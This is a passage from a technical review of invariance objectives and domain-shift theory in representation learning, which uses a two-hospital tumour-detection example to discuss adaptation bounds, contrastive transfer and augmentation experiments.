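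Lewis and colleagues tested how a projector affects ordinary contrastive learning on their coloured digits, comparing no projector with linear and two-layer projectors of different output sizes. Adding a projector lowered accuracy on both familiar and new colours, and with larger projectors the domain seemed easier to classify from the encoder's output. They suggest that the projector learned to ignore the domain while the encoder did not, so the invariance was lost when the projector was discarded. This was one small experiment on digits, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis. If it holds for pathology encoders, the pre-training loss could indicate near-perfect agreement between stains while hospital A's linear probe still receives features that identify the hospital.

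## Theory: what invariance guarantees and whether transfer needs it

Suppose an invariance objective has worked completely, so that no classifier can tell hospital A's representations from hospital B's. A tumour detector trained at hospital A then receives the same mix of inputs at both hospitals, but this does not guarantee that it will be equally accurate at both. Theorists have worked out what else must hold, and some have found conditions under which a detector transfers even though the hospital is still obvious from the representation.

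### The bound that motivates invariance

Most of this work starts from a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers with two classes. Call hospital A, which supplies the labels, the source domain $S$, and hospital B the target domain $T$. Let $h$ be a classifier from some family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates in the two domains. Then

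$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the total error of the single classifier that does best on both hospitals together. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how differently the two hospitals' data look to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Half of it is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees at hospital A and how often it disagrees at hospital B. (When researchers estimate the divergence from a finite sample, the bound gains a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.)

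To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves the minimum in $\lambda$. At hospital B, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at hospital B exceeds their rate at hospital A by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. At hospital A they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms to the error of $h^*$ at hospital B gives the bound.

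A domain classifier can estimate the divergence if it is flexible enough to represent the disagreements between two tumour classifiers. If the best such domain classifier is wrong on a fraction $e_A$ of hospital A's patches and $e_B$ of hospital B's, half the divergence is $1 - e_A - e_B$. Suppose the domain classifier is wrong on 40% of patches at each hospital, the tumour classifier is wrong on 5% of hospital A's patches, and $\lambda$ is 0.03. The tumour classifier's error at hospital B is then at most $0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.28$. If the domain classifier is instead wrong on only 1% of patches at each hospital, half the divergence is 0.98 and the bound is 1.06, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

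This is the argument for invariance objectives. Labels from hospital A let developers reduce the source error, and unlabelled patches from both hospitals let them reduce the divergence. Domain-adversarial training reduces the divergence almost literally, because its domain classifier estimates it. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without labels from hospital B, so developers usually assume it is small. Ben-David and colleagues warned that when $\lambda$ is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and training on hospital A alone cannot produce a good classifier for hospital B.

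The bound also can't predict failure. It guarantees almost nothing for an encoder like Phikon-v2, whose features reveal the medical centre, but the detector may still work well at a new hospital.

### Perfectly matched features, reversed labels

The encoder itself can break the assumption that $\lambda$ is small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed this with a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Suppose each patch is described by one number $x$. Hospital A's patches are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and hospital B's between 1 and 2. A patch shows tumour exactly when $x$ lies between −½ and 3/2, so tumour occupies the upper half of hospital A's range and the lower half of hospital B's. A classifier that tests for this interval makes no mistakes at either hospital, so $\lambda$ is 0.

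If the encoder now adds 1 to every value from hospital A and subtracts 1 from every value from hospital B, both sets of representations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But tumour now lies above ½ for hospital A and below ½ for hospital B. A detector that learns the threshold from hospital A has zero source error and is wrong on every patch from hospital B. No other classifier on this representation does better overall, because any prediction for a given value is right at one hospital and wrong at the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

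The bound still holds because the encoder has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The source error and the divergence are both zero, so monitoring only those two would not reveal this increase.

A different encoder matches the hospitals just as well and transfers perfectly. It maps hospital B's values to $2 - x$ instead of $x - 1$, which also spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 but puts tumour above ½ at both hospitals. A penalty on the divergence is zero for both encoders, so it doesn't favour the one that transfers. A loss that compares matched pairs of scans would penalise the $x - 1$ encoder, because if both hospitals scanned the same tumour tissue, that encoder would put the two scans on opposite sides of ½.

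Zhao and colleagues also derived a bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. That term is zero under covariate shift, the common assumption that inputs may change in frequency but each keeps its label. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* cautions that this assumption can hold for the inputs but not for the representation. In the example, it holds trivially for the original patches because the two hospitals share no values of $x$. After encoding, every value between 0 and 1 has one label at hospital A and the opposite label at hospital B.

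### A floor on error when class proportions differ

Even without any reversal, perfect matching causes errors when the hospitals have different tumour rates. Suppose again that 10% of patches contain tumour at hospital A and 40% do at hospital B. If the representations have the same distribution at both hospitals, any detector flags the same share of patches at both. A detector that is perfect at hospital A flags 10%, so it must miss tumour in at least 30% of hospital B's patches. Flagging more patches can reduce the misses at hospital B but adds false positives at hospital A, and the two hospitals' error rates still sum to at least 30%.

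Zhao and colleagues proved a general floor of this sort, which also covers representations that match only partly:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2.$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The formula applies it to the hospitals' labels $Y$ and to their representations $Z$, and the floor holds when the labels differ at least as much as the representations. Better matching shrinks the distance between representations, which raises the floor. With the proportions above and perfect matching, the formula gives about 4.6%, far below the 30% from the direct count. Zhao and colleagues note that their floor is not always the tightest possible. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this line of argument that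 learning invariant representations while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed whenever label proportions differ.

This is a particular problem for pre-training, because the developers of a general encoder don't know which downstream tasks others will use it for, so they can't check whether the classes will have equal proportions in every domain.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect by using domain-adversarial training to transfer between three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, each with different proportions of each digit. In four transfers, target accuracy rose within fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept increasing. The decline is consistent with their explanation, but also with a gradual mixing-up of classes like the one in the interval example, and the accuracy curves alone aren't enough to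 distinguish the two.

### Conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient

Matching whole distributions is therefore stricter than necessary, but a small source error does not ensure a small target error. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) asked exactly what a representation needs. They assume that the best prediction for an input is the same in every domain where that input occurs, and that every domain includes inputs for each possible best prediction (for tumour detection, both tumour and normal patches). They then consider classifiers trained on the frozen representation with unlimited data from one domain. Many classifiers may tie for the lowest source error, and they score the representation by the one with the highest target error.

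By this standard a representation is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions. It has to be discriminative, meaning that a single classifier on the representation reaches the lowest possible error in all domains at once. And its support, the set of representations that can occur at all, has to be the same in each domain:

$$\mathrm{supp}\,p(Z \mid d) = \mathrm{supp}\,p(Z) \quad \text{for every domain } d.$$

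The reversing encoder fails because it isn't discriminative across both hospitals. Unequal class proportions, however, are no longer a problem. An encoder that maps all tumour patches to one point and all normal patches to another has the same support at both hospitals, even if tumour makes up 10% of patches at one and 40% at the other, and it transfers perfectly. The older requirement of equal distributions would have ruled this encoder out.

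Matching support is needed because the scoring is worst-case. If hospital B produces a representation that hospital A never does, hospital A's labels don't constrain the prediction for that representation. Some classifier with the lowest source error then gets it wrong, and the definition counts that classifier. A linear probe has much less freedom, since its weights fix its predictions everywhere. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the support condition could probably be weaker for a restricted family of classifiers.

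They also prove that some knowledge of the target is necessary. If a representation is chosen using the source alone, then for every target domain outside the source's support on which it beats a constant representation, there are many others on which it does worse. They measured the effect on PACS, a collection of images in four styles such as photographs and sketches, and imitated the worst case by training the classifiers on source data mixed with wrongly labelled target data. The average log-probability of the correct label on the target was −0.8 (equivalent to a probability of about 45%) when the encoder had trained on all four styles, and −4.2 (about 1.5%) when it had not trained on the target style.

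Labels from every domain are rarely available in pre-training. Ruan and colleagues show that label-preserving augmentations can replace them if the augmentations are domain-agnostic, meaning that every domain yields the same set of possible augmented versions. Cropping and recolouring aren't domain-agnostic across sketches and photographs, but captions nearly are, since a drawing and a photograph of a dog may have the same description. They offer this as one reason for the robustness of CLIP, OpenAI's encoder trained to match 400 million images with their captions. As support, they cite DINO, an encoder trained with ordinary image edits, which did much worse in their tests. But DINO was trained on far fewer images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the augmentations.

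Ruan and colleagues' tests of an added invariance term are better controlled. They froze a small version of CLIP, put a trainable network on top and trained it with and without a term that makes the domain harder to infer. They then tested a linear classifier on an unseen domain in five image collections. The term raised accuracy by 1.0, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0 points on four collections and lowered it by 0.2 on the fifth, a set of wildlife-camera images. The gains are small, and the encoder's settings were chosen using target data, which inflates the accuracy of both versions.

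In a second test, the term needed no domain labels and penalised information that didn't help match an image with its caption. Average accuracy on seven shifted versions of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, was 51.3% with the term and 50.0% without it. CLIP scored 52.6% before this further training, so training without the term lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the 1.3 points the term added. Ruan and colleagues attribute the loss to the shallow retraining and possibly to poorer data.

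### Transfer without invariance

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave a rival account in which transfer doesn't require the domains to look alike. They start from the chance that augmentation makes two images similar. A small crop of a clock sketch, with its colours removed, might resemble a crop of a clock photograph or a butterfly sketch. It is less likely to resemble a crop of a butterfly photograph, because both the object and the style would have to change. The researchers call the chance of such a resemblance between two groups of images their connectivity, where each group has one class and one domain.

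Take four inputs in the order clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo, butterfly photo. Given one augmented view, let the other view in its pair come from the same class and domain with probability 0.5, from the same class in the other domain with probability 0.2, from the other class in the same domain with probability 0.2, and from the group that differs in both with probability 0.1. (These weights are chosen for easy arithmetic.) They form the matrix

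$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Shen and colleagues analyse a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to solve than InfoNCE:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\cdot g(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)\cdot g(x'))^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image and $x'$ is a random view. The loss is lowest when the product $g(x)\cdot g(x')$ equals the number of times more often than chance the two inputs form a pair. Chance here is ¼, so the ideal products are 2.0 for an input with itself, 0.8 for inputs that differ in class or domain, and 0.4 for inputs that differ in both.

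An encoder with four features could match these values exactly, but one with three has to approximate them. The best approximation comes from the eigenvectors of $W$ with the three largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The pattern with +1 for clocks and −1 for butterflies has an eigenvalue of 0.4, because the first row of $W$ gives $0.5 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and the other rows also give 0.4 times the original value. The table lists all four patterns, with their eigenvalues for these weights and for a second set discussed below.

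| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The encoder keeps the constant, domain and class patterns and drops the interaction pattern. Each feature is one of the kept patterns multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, so a clock sketch becomes (1, 0.63, 0.63), a butterfly sketch (1, 0.63, −0.63), a clock photo (1, −0.63, 0.63) and a butterfly photo (1, −0.63, −0.63).

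Suppose we train a linear head on the two sketches. They differ only in the class feature, so the head with the smallest weights that separates them uses only that feature, and it labels both photos correctly. The representation isn't invariant, because the sign of the domain feature always shows whether an input is a sketch or a photo. The head still transfers perfectly because it ignores the direction that carries the domain information.

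Suppose the weight for pairs with the same class but different domains is swapped with the weight for pairs that differ in both, so that a clock sketch is paired with a butterfly photo (0.2) more often than with a clock photo (0.1). The class pattern's eigenvalue falls to 0.2 and the interaction's rises to 0.4, so the encoder drops the class pattern and keeps the interaction. The two patterns are identical on sketches, so a head trained there again makes no mistakes, but they are opposite on photos, where the head labels the clock a butterfly and the butterfly a clock. The same reversal occurred in the interval example, but here pre-training did not require the encoder to match the domains.

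For more classes, Shen and colleagues model the connections as a random graph with $n$ inputs in each group. They assume that augmentation most often keeps both class and domain, less often changes one of them and least often changes both. Under these assumptions, they prove that a linear head's target error shrinks as $n$ grows, and that another linear classifier can identify the domain with an error that also shrinks. In another construction, contrastive pre-training gives zero target error, while ERM and domain-adversarial training can both minimise their losses and still misclassify a third of the target. This is because augmentation cannot turn any labelled source image into certain target images, so those two losses do not determine how those images are labelled. Shen and colleagues describe the random-graph model as highly stylised, since it requires every input to be equally common.

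### Tests of the connectivity account

Contrastive features stayed tied to the domain in an experiment by Shen and colleagues on DomainNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles. They compared an encoder trained with SwAV, which they treat as a contrastive method, with one from domain-adversarial training that used the same augmentations. Within a single class, classifiers told two styles apart with an error of about 8% on SwAV's features and 14% on the domain-adversarial ones, while guessing would give 50%. The adversarial encoder was therefore also far from invariant, so the result doesn't show what complete invariance would have done.

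Despite the extra domain information, SwAV was almost as accurate as the domain-adversarial network on DomainNet, averaging 44.9% on target images across the 12 pairs of source and target style, against 45.8%. SwAV did better on Living-17 (75.1% against 71.3%) and Entity-30 (62.0% against 57.5%), two benchmarks made from ImageNet in which the target contains different subtypes of each class, such as other breeds of dog. Pre-training on unlabelled images from further related domains raised SwAV's DomainNet average to 51.7%.

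The account also predicts which transfers should go well. Shen and colleagues estimated the connectivity of two groups from how often a classifier confused their augmented images. They then computed two ratios, dividing the connectivity of groups that share only a class, and of groups that share only a domain, by the connectivity of groups that share neither. A formula with these ratios explained most of the variation in SwAV's target accuracy across the 12 DomainNet pairs ($R^2 = 0.78$). This is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ suggests, because they fitted two free exponents to only 12 points, and they fitted the improvement over the worst source for each target. Still, the fit was much poorer for non-contrastive methods, with an average $R^2$ of 0.21, so the ratios seem to track something specific to contrastive pre-training.

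An intervention on Living-17 gives stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate source from target images, then pre-trained only on the images it classified most confidently, which are the least likely to bridge the two domains. Target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than after pre-training on random subsets of the same size. At all five subset sizes, it was also lower than after pre-training on the images the classifier was least confident about. The number of images cannot explain these drops, but confidently classified images may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to connectivity.

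Shen and colleagues also checked whether class and domain occupy separate directions, as in the clock example. The weights of linear class classifiers and domain classifiers were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. If the example is right, class classifiers trained separately on the source and the target should have parallel weights, but their similarity was only 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. The directions that encode class therefore agreed only partly across domains. Shen and colleagues suggest that connectivity may also explain failures, such as the poor results of contrastive pre-training on the wildlife-camera task.

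### A weaker condition on the connections

The clock example needed augmentation to change the class alone more often than class and domain together. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond Separability* that transfer depends instead on a target image having stronger connections to its own class in the source than to other source classes.

A simple head shows why. It averages the representations of each source class and assigns a new input to the class whose average has the larger product with the input's representation. If the encoder keeps all four patterns, a clock photo's product is 0.8 with the clock sketch and 0.4 with the butterfly sketch, so the head chooses clock. Both numbers come from connections between photos and sketches and don't depend on the chance that a clock sketch turns into a butterfly sketch.

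An earlier theory of a related method required cross-domain connections within a class to be stronger than connections between classes in one domain. HaoChen and colleagues point out that this condition cannot explain what Shen and colleagues observed with photos and sketches of cats and dogs. A head trained on photos to tell dogs from cats also worked on sketches, and a head trained on dogs to tell photos from sketches also worked on cats. The older condition can hold for at most one of these tasks, while the weaker one can hold for both.

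However, the theorem requires a wide margin. In its main form, every target image must be several times more connected to its own source class than to any other. The proof uses a factor of 8, while the factor in the clock example is only 2. A second theorem requires the margin only on average, but it also assumes that no class within a domain splits into nearly separate parts.

HaoChen and colleagues also improve the head by multiplying the class averages by the covariance matrix of the representations, which gives more weight to features that vary more. In the clock example, this multiplies each feature's contribution by its eigenvalue. The class pattern's contribution to the clock photo's margin falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the amount the interaction subtracts falls from 0.4 to 0.08, so the interaction cancels a quarter of the class pattern's contribution instead of half. Repeating the step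 too often does harm because it eventually erases the connections between matching classes as well.

The practical effect was large. With one pre-trained encoder for each benchmark, the heads had these target accuracies:

| Head on frozen features | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages with the covariance step | 72.0% | 65.1% |

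The class-average head was less accurate than the linear probe on the source, so choosing a head by source accuracy would have picked the worst one for the target. HaoChen and colleagues also took their features from the projector's output, because this gave significantly better results. That fits Lewis and colleagues' hypothesis that some of the useful invariance is in the projector, although HaoChen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

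### How far the class averages move

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, measure shift by the movement of each class's average representation. Let $\mu_c$ be the average for class $c$ in the pre-training data and $\mu'_c$ the average in the downstream data, and define the mean shift $\delta_c = \mu_c - \mu'_c$. They bound the downstream loss of a class-average head by a quantity that depends on the contrastive loss, minus a correction

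$$B = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell'\big(g(x)\cdot(\mu'_{+} - \mu'_{-})\big)\; g(x)\cdot(\delta_{+} - \delta_{-})\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the margin, $\ell'$ is its slope, and the subscripts mark the correct class and a wrong one. If no average moves, $B$ is zero and the bound reduces to an older one without shift. If no average moves by more than $\epsilon$, no representation is longer than $R$ and the slope of the loss is never steeper than $L$, the correction adds at most $2LR\epsilon$. With $L = R = 1$, a movement of 0.1 adds at most 0.2 to the loss. A movement of 0.5 could add 1, which is the loss of a head that cannot distinguish the classes at all.

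$B$ depends on the two shifts only through their difference. If a new stain moves the tumour average and the normal average by the same vector, the correction is zero however far they move. This happens in the clock example with its original weights, where going from sketch to photo moves both classes equally along the domain feature. An invariance objective that removed this common movement would make the domain harder to identify but leave the bound unchanged. To change the bound, the objective would have to reduce movements that differ between classes.

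The result has three weaknesses. First, the main theorem sets $B$ to its largest value over all permitted shifts and subtracts it in the bound, so permitting larger shifts would improve the guarantee. The version above comes from a lemma that uses the actual shifts, which avoids this problem. Second, the proof shifts only the averages and still draws the inputs to be classified from the pre-training distribution. Third, the head uses averages from the downstream data, so the bound covers a change between pre-training and adaptation. In the running example, the change comes later, between adapting the detector at hospital A and using it at hospital B.

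### What the theories assume about adaptation

Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound and Zhao and colleagues' lower bound hold for any encoder, including a fully fine-tuned one. But after fine-tuning, every term in the bounds refers to the fine-tuned representation. A small divergence measured at the end of pre-training is therefore no evidence about the detector unless the encoder stays frozen.

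The positive results are narrower because they assume a fixed encoder. Ruan and colleagues allow any classifier on top of it. The theorems of HaoChen and colleagues and of Alvandi and Rezaei cover heads built from class averages, not the linear probe that most developers would train. ReLIC's theorem concerns predictions from a given representation. Shen and colleagues analyse a linear head with a squared-error loss and a small penalty on its weights, but they fine-tuned both the encoder and the head in their experiments.

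In the clock example, suppose that after full fine-tuning the network's score for "clock" is $a$ times the class pattern plus $b$ times the interaction pattern. The two patterns agree on sketches and are opposite on photos, so a clock sketch scores $a + b$ and a clock photo scores $a - b$. The labelled sketches therefore determine only the sum, and fine-tuning can raise $b$ as easily as $a$ without changing source accuracy. If the encoder is frozen and has dropped the interaction, $b$ has to be zero. If the encoder's weights can change, $b$ starts at zero but can grow, and the photos stay correctly labelled only while $b$ is smaller than $a$. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned networks did transfer, so pre-training must still have influenced the result, but their theorem doesn't explain why.

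## Controlled experiments with known transformations

Speicher and colleagues generated the images for their paired experiments and chose every difference between them, so they know which invariances a model needs. Nobody can list every difference between slides from two real hospitals, so nobody knows exactly which invariances a tumour detector needs.

### Pairs of models that differ in one respect

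Each image in the Transforms-2D dataset shows one of 61 objects, such as a banana or a sock, pasted onto one of 867 photographs of natural scenes. Each object is its own class and has only one source photograph, so two images of the banana class differ only in their background and in the transformations applied to the banana. There are 18 types of transformation. Six change the object's geometry, such as rotation, six change its colours or tones, and six degrade it, such as blur or noise. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

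For each experiment, the researchers drew 30 objects and three types of transformation for pre-training, and the same number of each for the target task. They then pre-trained two models. For example, if the target objects are rotated, blurred and posterised (reduced to fewer colours), one model learns to classify the pre-training objects under those same transformations, while the other learns to classify them when they are moved, rescaled and colour-inverted. The researchers then froze both encoders and trained a new linear layer on each for the target task. They repeated each experiment ten times with new draws.

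This design limits what the experiment can show in two ways. First, pre-training is ordinary classification with labels, and the encoder becomes invariant because an object keeps its label however the software transforms it. The experiment therefore tests how much having an invariance helps, not how well any particular objective produces one. Second, the linear layer's training and test images undergo the same transformations. The distribution shifts between pre-training and adaptation but not between adaptation and testing, so the accuracies below are ID accuracies.

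To compare the effect of invariance with that of other factors, Speicher and colleagues also varied the number of pre-training images (from 1,000 to 500,000), the network architecture (five in total), and how many of the target objects appeared in pre-training (none, some or all).

Both models in a pair did about equally well in pre-training, so pre-training accuracy did not predict which would transfer better. On the target task, the model with matching transformations did much better in every comparison. Even the worst matched model beat the best mismatched one, so pre-training on 1,000 images with the right transformations helped more than pre-training on 500,000 with the wrong ones. The choice of objects was the only other factor with an effect of similar size, and only among the mismatched models.

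The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The researchers pre-trained on half the classes, transferred to the other half and used the 18 transformations as augmentations. Matched models still outperformed mismatched ones, in most cases by 10% to 20%, but here more data could make up for a mismatch. A mismatched model with 4,500 images per class outperformed a matched one with 200, though not one with 1,000. Speicher and colleagues estimate that compensating for the wrong invariances on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 20 times as many images.

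They suggest that this is partly because real photographs already contain many transformations. A larger set of car photographs shows cars from more angles and in more colours, so it may also teach the encoder to ignore angle and colour. If so, the CIFAR comparison is partly between two sources of invariance.

### Missing and surplus invariances

Developers rarely know exactly which transformations a downstream task will involve. To see what happens when pre-training uses the wrong ones, Speicher and colleagues built eight nested sets, the first with one type of transformation and each later set with one more. They pre-trained a model on each set and tested it on tasks built from all eight.

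A model whose set of transformations included all those in the target task reached almost 100% accuracy, however many unnecessary ones it had also learned to ignore. Accuracy dropped if even one required transformation was missing, and dropped further as more were missing. This favours training with a wide range of augmentations, but extra invariance was bound to do little harm in this experiment, because the task was always to name the object, and rotating or recolouring an object doesn't change its name.

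### How far an invariance travels

An encoder trained on rotated objects might learn to ignore rotation only for those objects. To test this, Speicher and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 18 transformations and measured its sensitivity (lower values mean more invariance) on increasingly unfamiliar images. The least familiar were patterns of random pixels pasted onto random backgrounds.

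| Test images | Trained transformation | Other transformations | Model trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The invariance stayed almost intact on new objects, but most of it was lost on random patterns. On CIFAR-10, the more realistic test, training with the transformation lowered sensitivity by only 0.07 relative to a model trained without transformations, compared with 0.25 on the pre-training objects. The CIFAR-10 scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. These figures are for ResNet-18. Sensitivity rose somewhat more on new objects in VGG-11 (from 0.12 to 0.19) and DenseNet-121 (from 0.16 to 0.24).

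Models pre-trained on the random patterns were about as invariant on CIFAR as models pre-trained on photographs of objects, so the content of the pre-training images seems to matter little for simple transformations. Speicher and colleagues caution that this holds only if the transformation can be applied to the pre-training images. For example, an image of random pixels can be rotated, but it contains no animal whose pose could change. A change of stain may be more like a change of pose, because dyes colour some parts of a cell more than others.

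Results differ on how well learned invariance transfers across datasets and classes. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), small two-layer networks trained with augmentation on handwritten digits had outputs that were about as invariant on a completely different dataset. But Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that networks trained on unbalanced data were much less invariant on classes with few examples, even for transformations that affect every class in the same way. Rebalancing the data did not solve the problem. An encoder that is invariant to the stain on common tissue might therefore still be sensitive to it on a rare tumour.

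Representations can also differ in sensitivity and still lead to the same predictions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* compares representations that lead to identical predictions. On one image collection, they differed by about 0.23 in sensitivity to colour changes and by about the same amount in sensitivity to cropping. These differences are on a different scale from the table's values.

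### When invariance removes what a task needs

Speicher and colleagues also designed an experiment in which invariance should hurt performance. They pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a model to classify the photographs, a task for which the objects were irrelevant. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear layer to identify the pasted objects. Its accuracy was 15%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten objects. With a model pre-trained on the same photographs without pasted objects, accuracy was 56%.

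The sensitivity scores are consistent with this. Swapping the pasted object changed the first model's representation by 0.08 and the second's by 0.21. The effect also occurred in reverse. A model trained to name the objects and ignore the photographs later classified the photographs with 13% accuracy, compared with 28% for a model trained on the objects only against a black background. When the objects appeared alone on black, a linear layer on the first model's features still named them almost perfectly, so that model had learned to ignore them only when a photograph was also present.

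In a follow-up experiment, the researchers pasted objects onto only some of the pre-training images, and accuracy at naming the objects fell sharply as soon as any images contained them. In another, they varied how strongly the objects predicted the photograph's class. The encoder kept more information about the objects as the correlation grew stronger, but its accuracy on the photographs hardly changed until the correlation was perfect. If pre-training labels were correlated with the hospital, an encoder might likewise keep information about the hospital, and its accuracy could still look normal.

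*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) directly varies how useful the erased feature is. The data are points on two interleaved spirals, one per class, and a fraction $p$ of one spiral's points also sits at a different height from the other spiral. With $p = 1$, a flat plane separates the classes. Augmentation that shifts points up or down removes the height cue, leaving only the spiral shapes to distinguish the classes. This lowered a small network's accuracy, and the drop grew with $p$. But height predicted the class in the test data too. If it had not, the correlation would have been spurious and erasing height could have helped.

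The same drawback appears with real photographs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, pre-trained encoders on about 125,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes with a contrastive method called MoCo. They trained one linear probe to classify the object and another to identify which of four orientations the image was in. Adding random rotation to the pre-training augmentations lowered orientation accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%) and object accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%.

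Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales examined this conflict over a wider range of tasks in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*. They compared three encoders, pre-trained with spatial augmentations, changes of appearance, and the default mixture. With the encoders frozen, the one trained for one kind of invariance performed better on some downstream tasks and the one trained for the other performed better on others, so the default mixture was not the best choice for every task. They also found that much of the invariance learned from artificial edits carried over to real changes in pose and lighting.

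### Accuracy on shifted photographs

Most of these tests use target data that resemble the adaptation data, but Xiao and colleagues also measured out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained linear probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and on ImageNet-C, which contains images corrupted by effects such as noise and blur.

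"What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning" runs these tests with its own method, LooC, which places several heads on one encoder during pre-training. One head is trained to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others is trained to ignore all but one. The encoder therefore has to keep the information those other heads use, such as the image's rotation or the surface texture that texture augmentation randomises.

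| Encoder | Ordinary photographs (ID) | ObjectNet (OOD) | ImageNet-C (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 81.0% | 29.2% | 48.2% |
| LooC with rotation | 80.2% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| LooC with texture | 81.0% | 30.1% | 51.3% |
| LooC with both | 79.4% | 33.3% | 46.5% |

Rotation augmentation raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 5 points and lowered it on ImageNet-C by 5.5. Texture augmentation helped mainly on ImageNet-C. In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, so developers could not have used it to choose an augmentation and would have needed to know which shift to expect.

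It is less clear that invariance caused the gain on ObjectNet. A linear probe could predict an image's rotation from the LooC encoder's features with 65.2% accuracy, slightly higher than from MoCo's. The LooC encoder thus did better on rotated objects even though it retained information about their rotation, much as Shen and colleagues' encoders transferred between drawing styles while retaining information about style. LooC changes both the loss and the augmentations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either.

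*seq-JEPA* (2025) offers some further evidence that an encoder can keep both kinds of information. In its tests on images of objects with known 3D rotations, older methods that classified objects well tended to predict rotation poorly, and vice versa. The new method gives the network the change of viewpoint as an extra input, and removing that input sharply reduced accuracy at predicting rotation but left classification accuracy about the same. The evaluation uses classification accuracy as its measure of invariance, so it cannot show whether more invariance makes classification more accurate.

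Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues better supports removing information. They trained a version with separate, larger heads and gave the linear probe different combinations of the heads' features. With only the features that were invariant to all three augmentations (colour, rotation and texture), the probe scored 78.5% on ordinary photographs and 48.0% on ImageNet-C. Adding features that recorded texture raised the score on ordinary photographs to 80.3% but lowered the ImageNet-C score to 44.1%. Texture helps to classify ordinary photographs, so a probe trained on them uses it and makes more errors when noise or blur disturbs it. A probe trained at hospital A would likewise tend to use a stain feature that helped there. But adding features that recorded rotation raised both scores, to 81.5% and 52.6%, so removing information does not reliably improve robustness.

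### Separating invariance from variety

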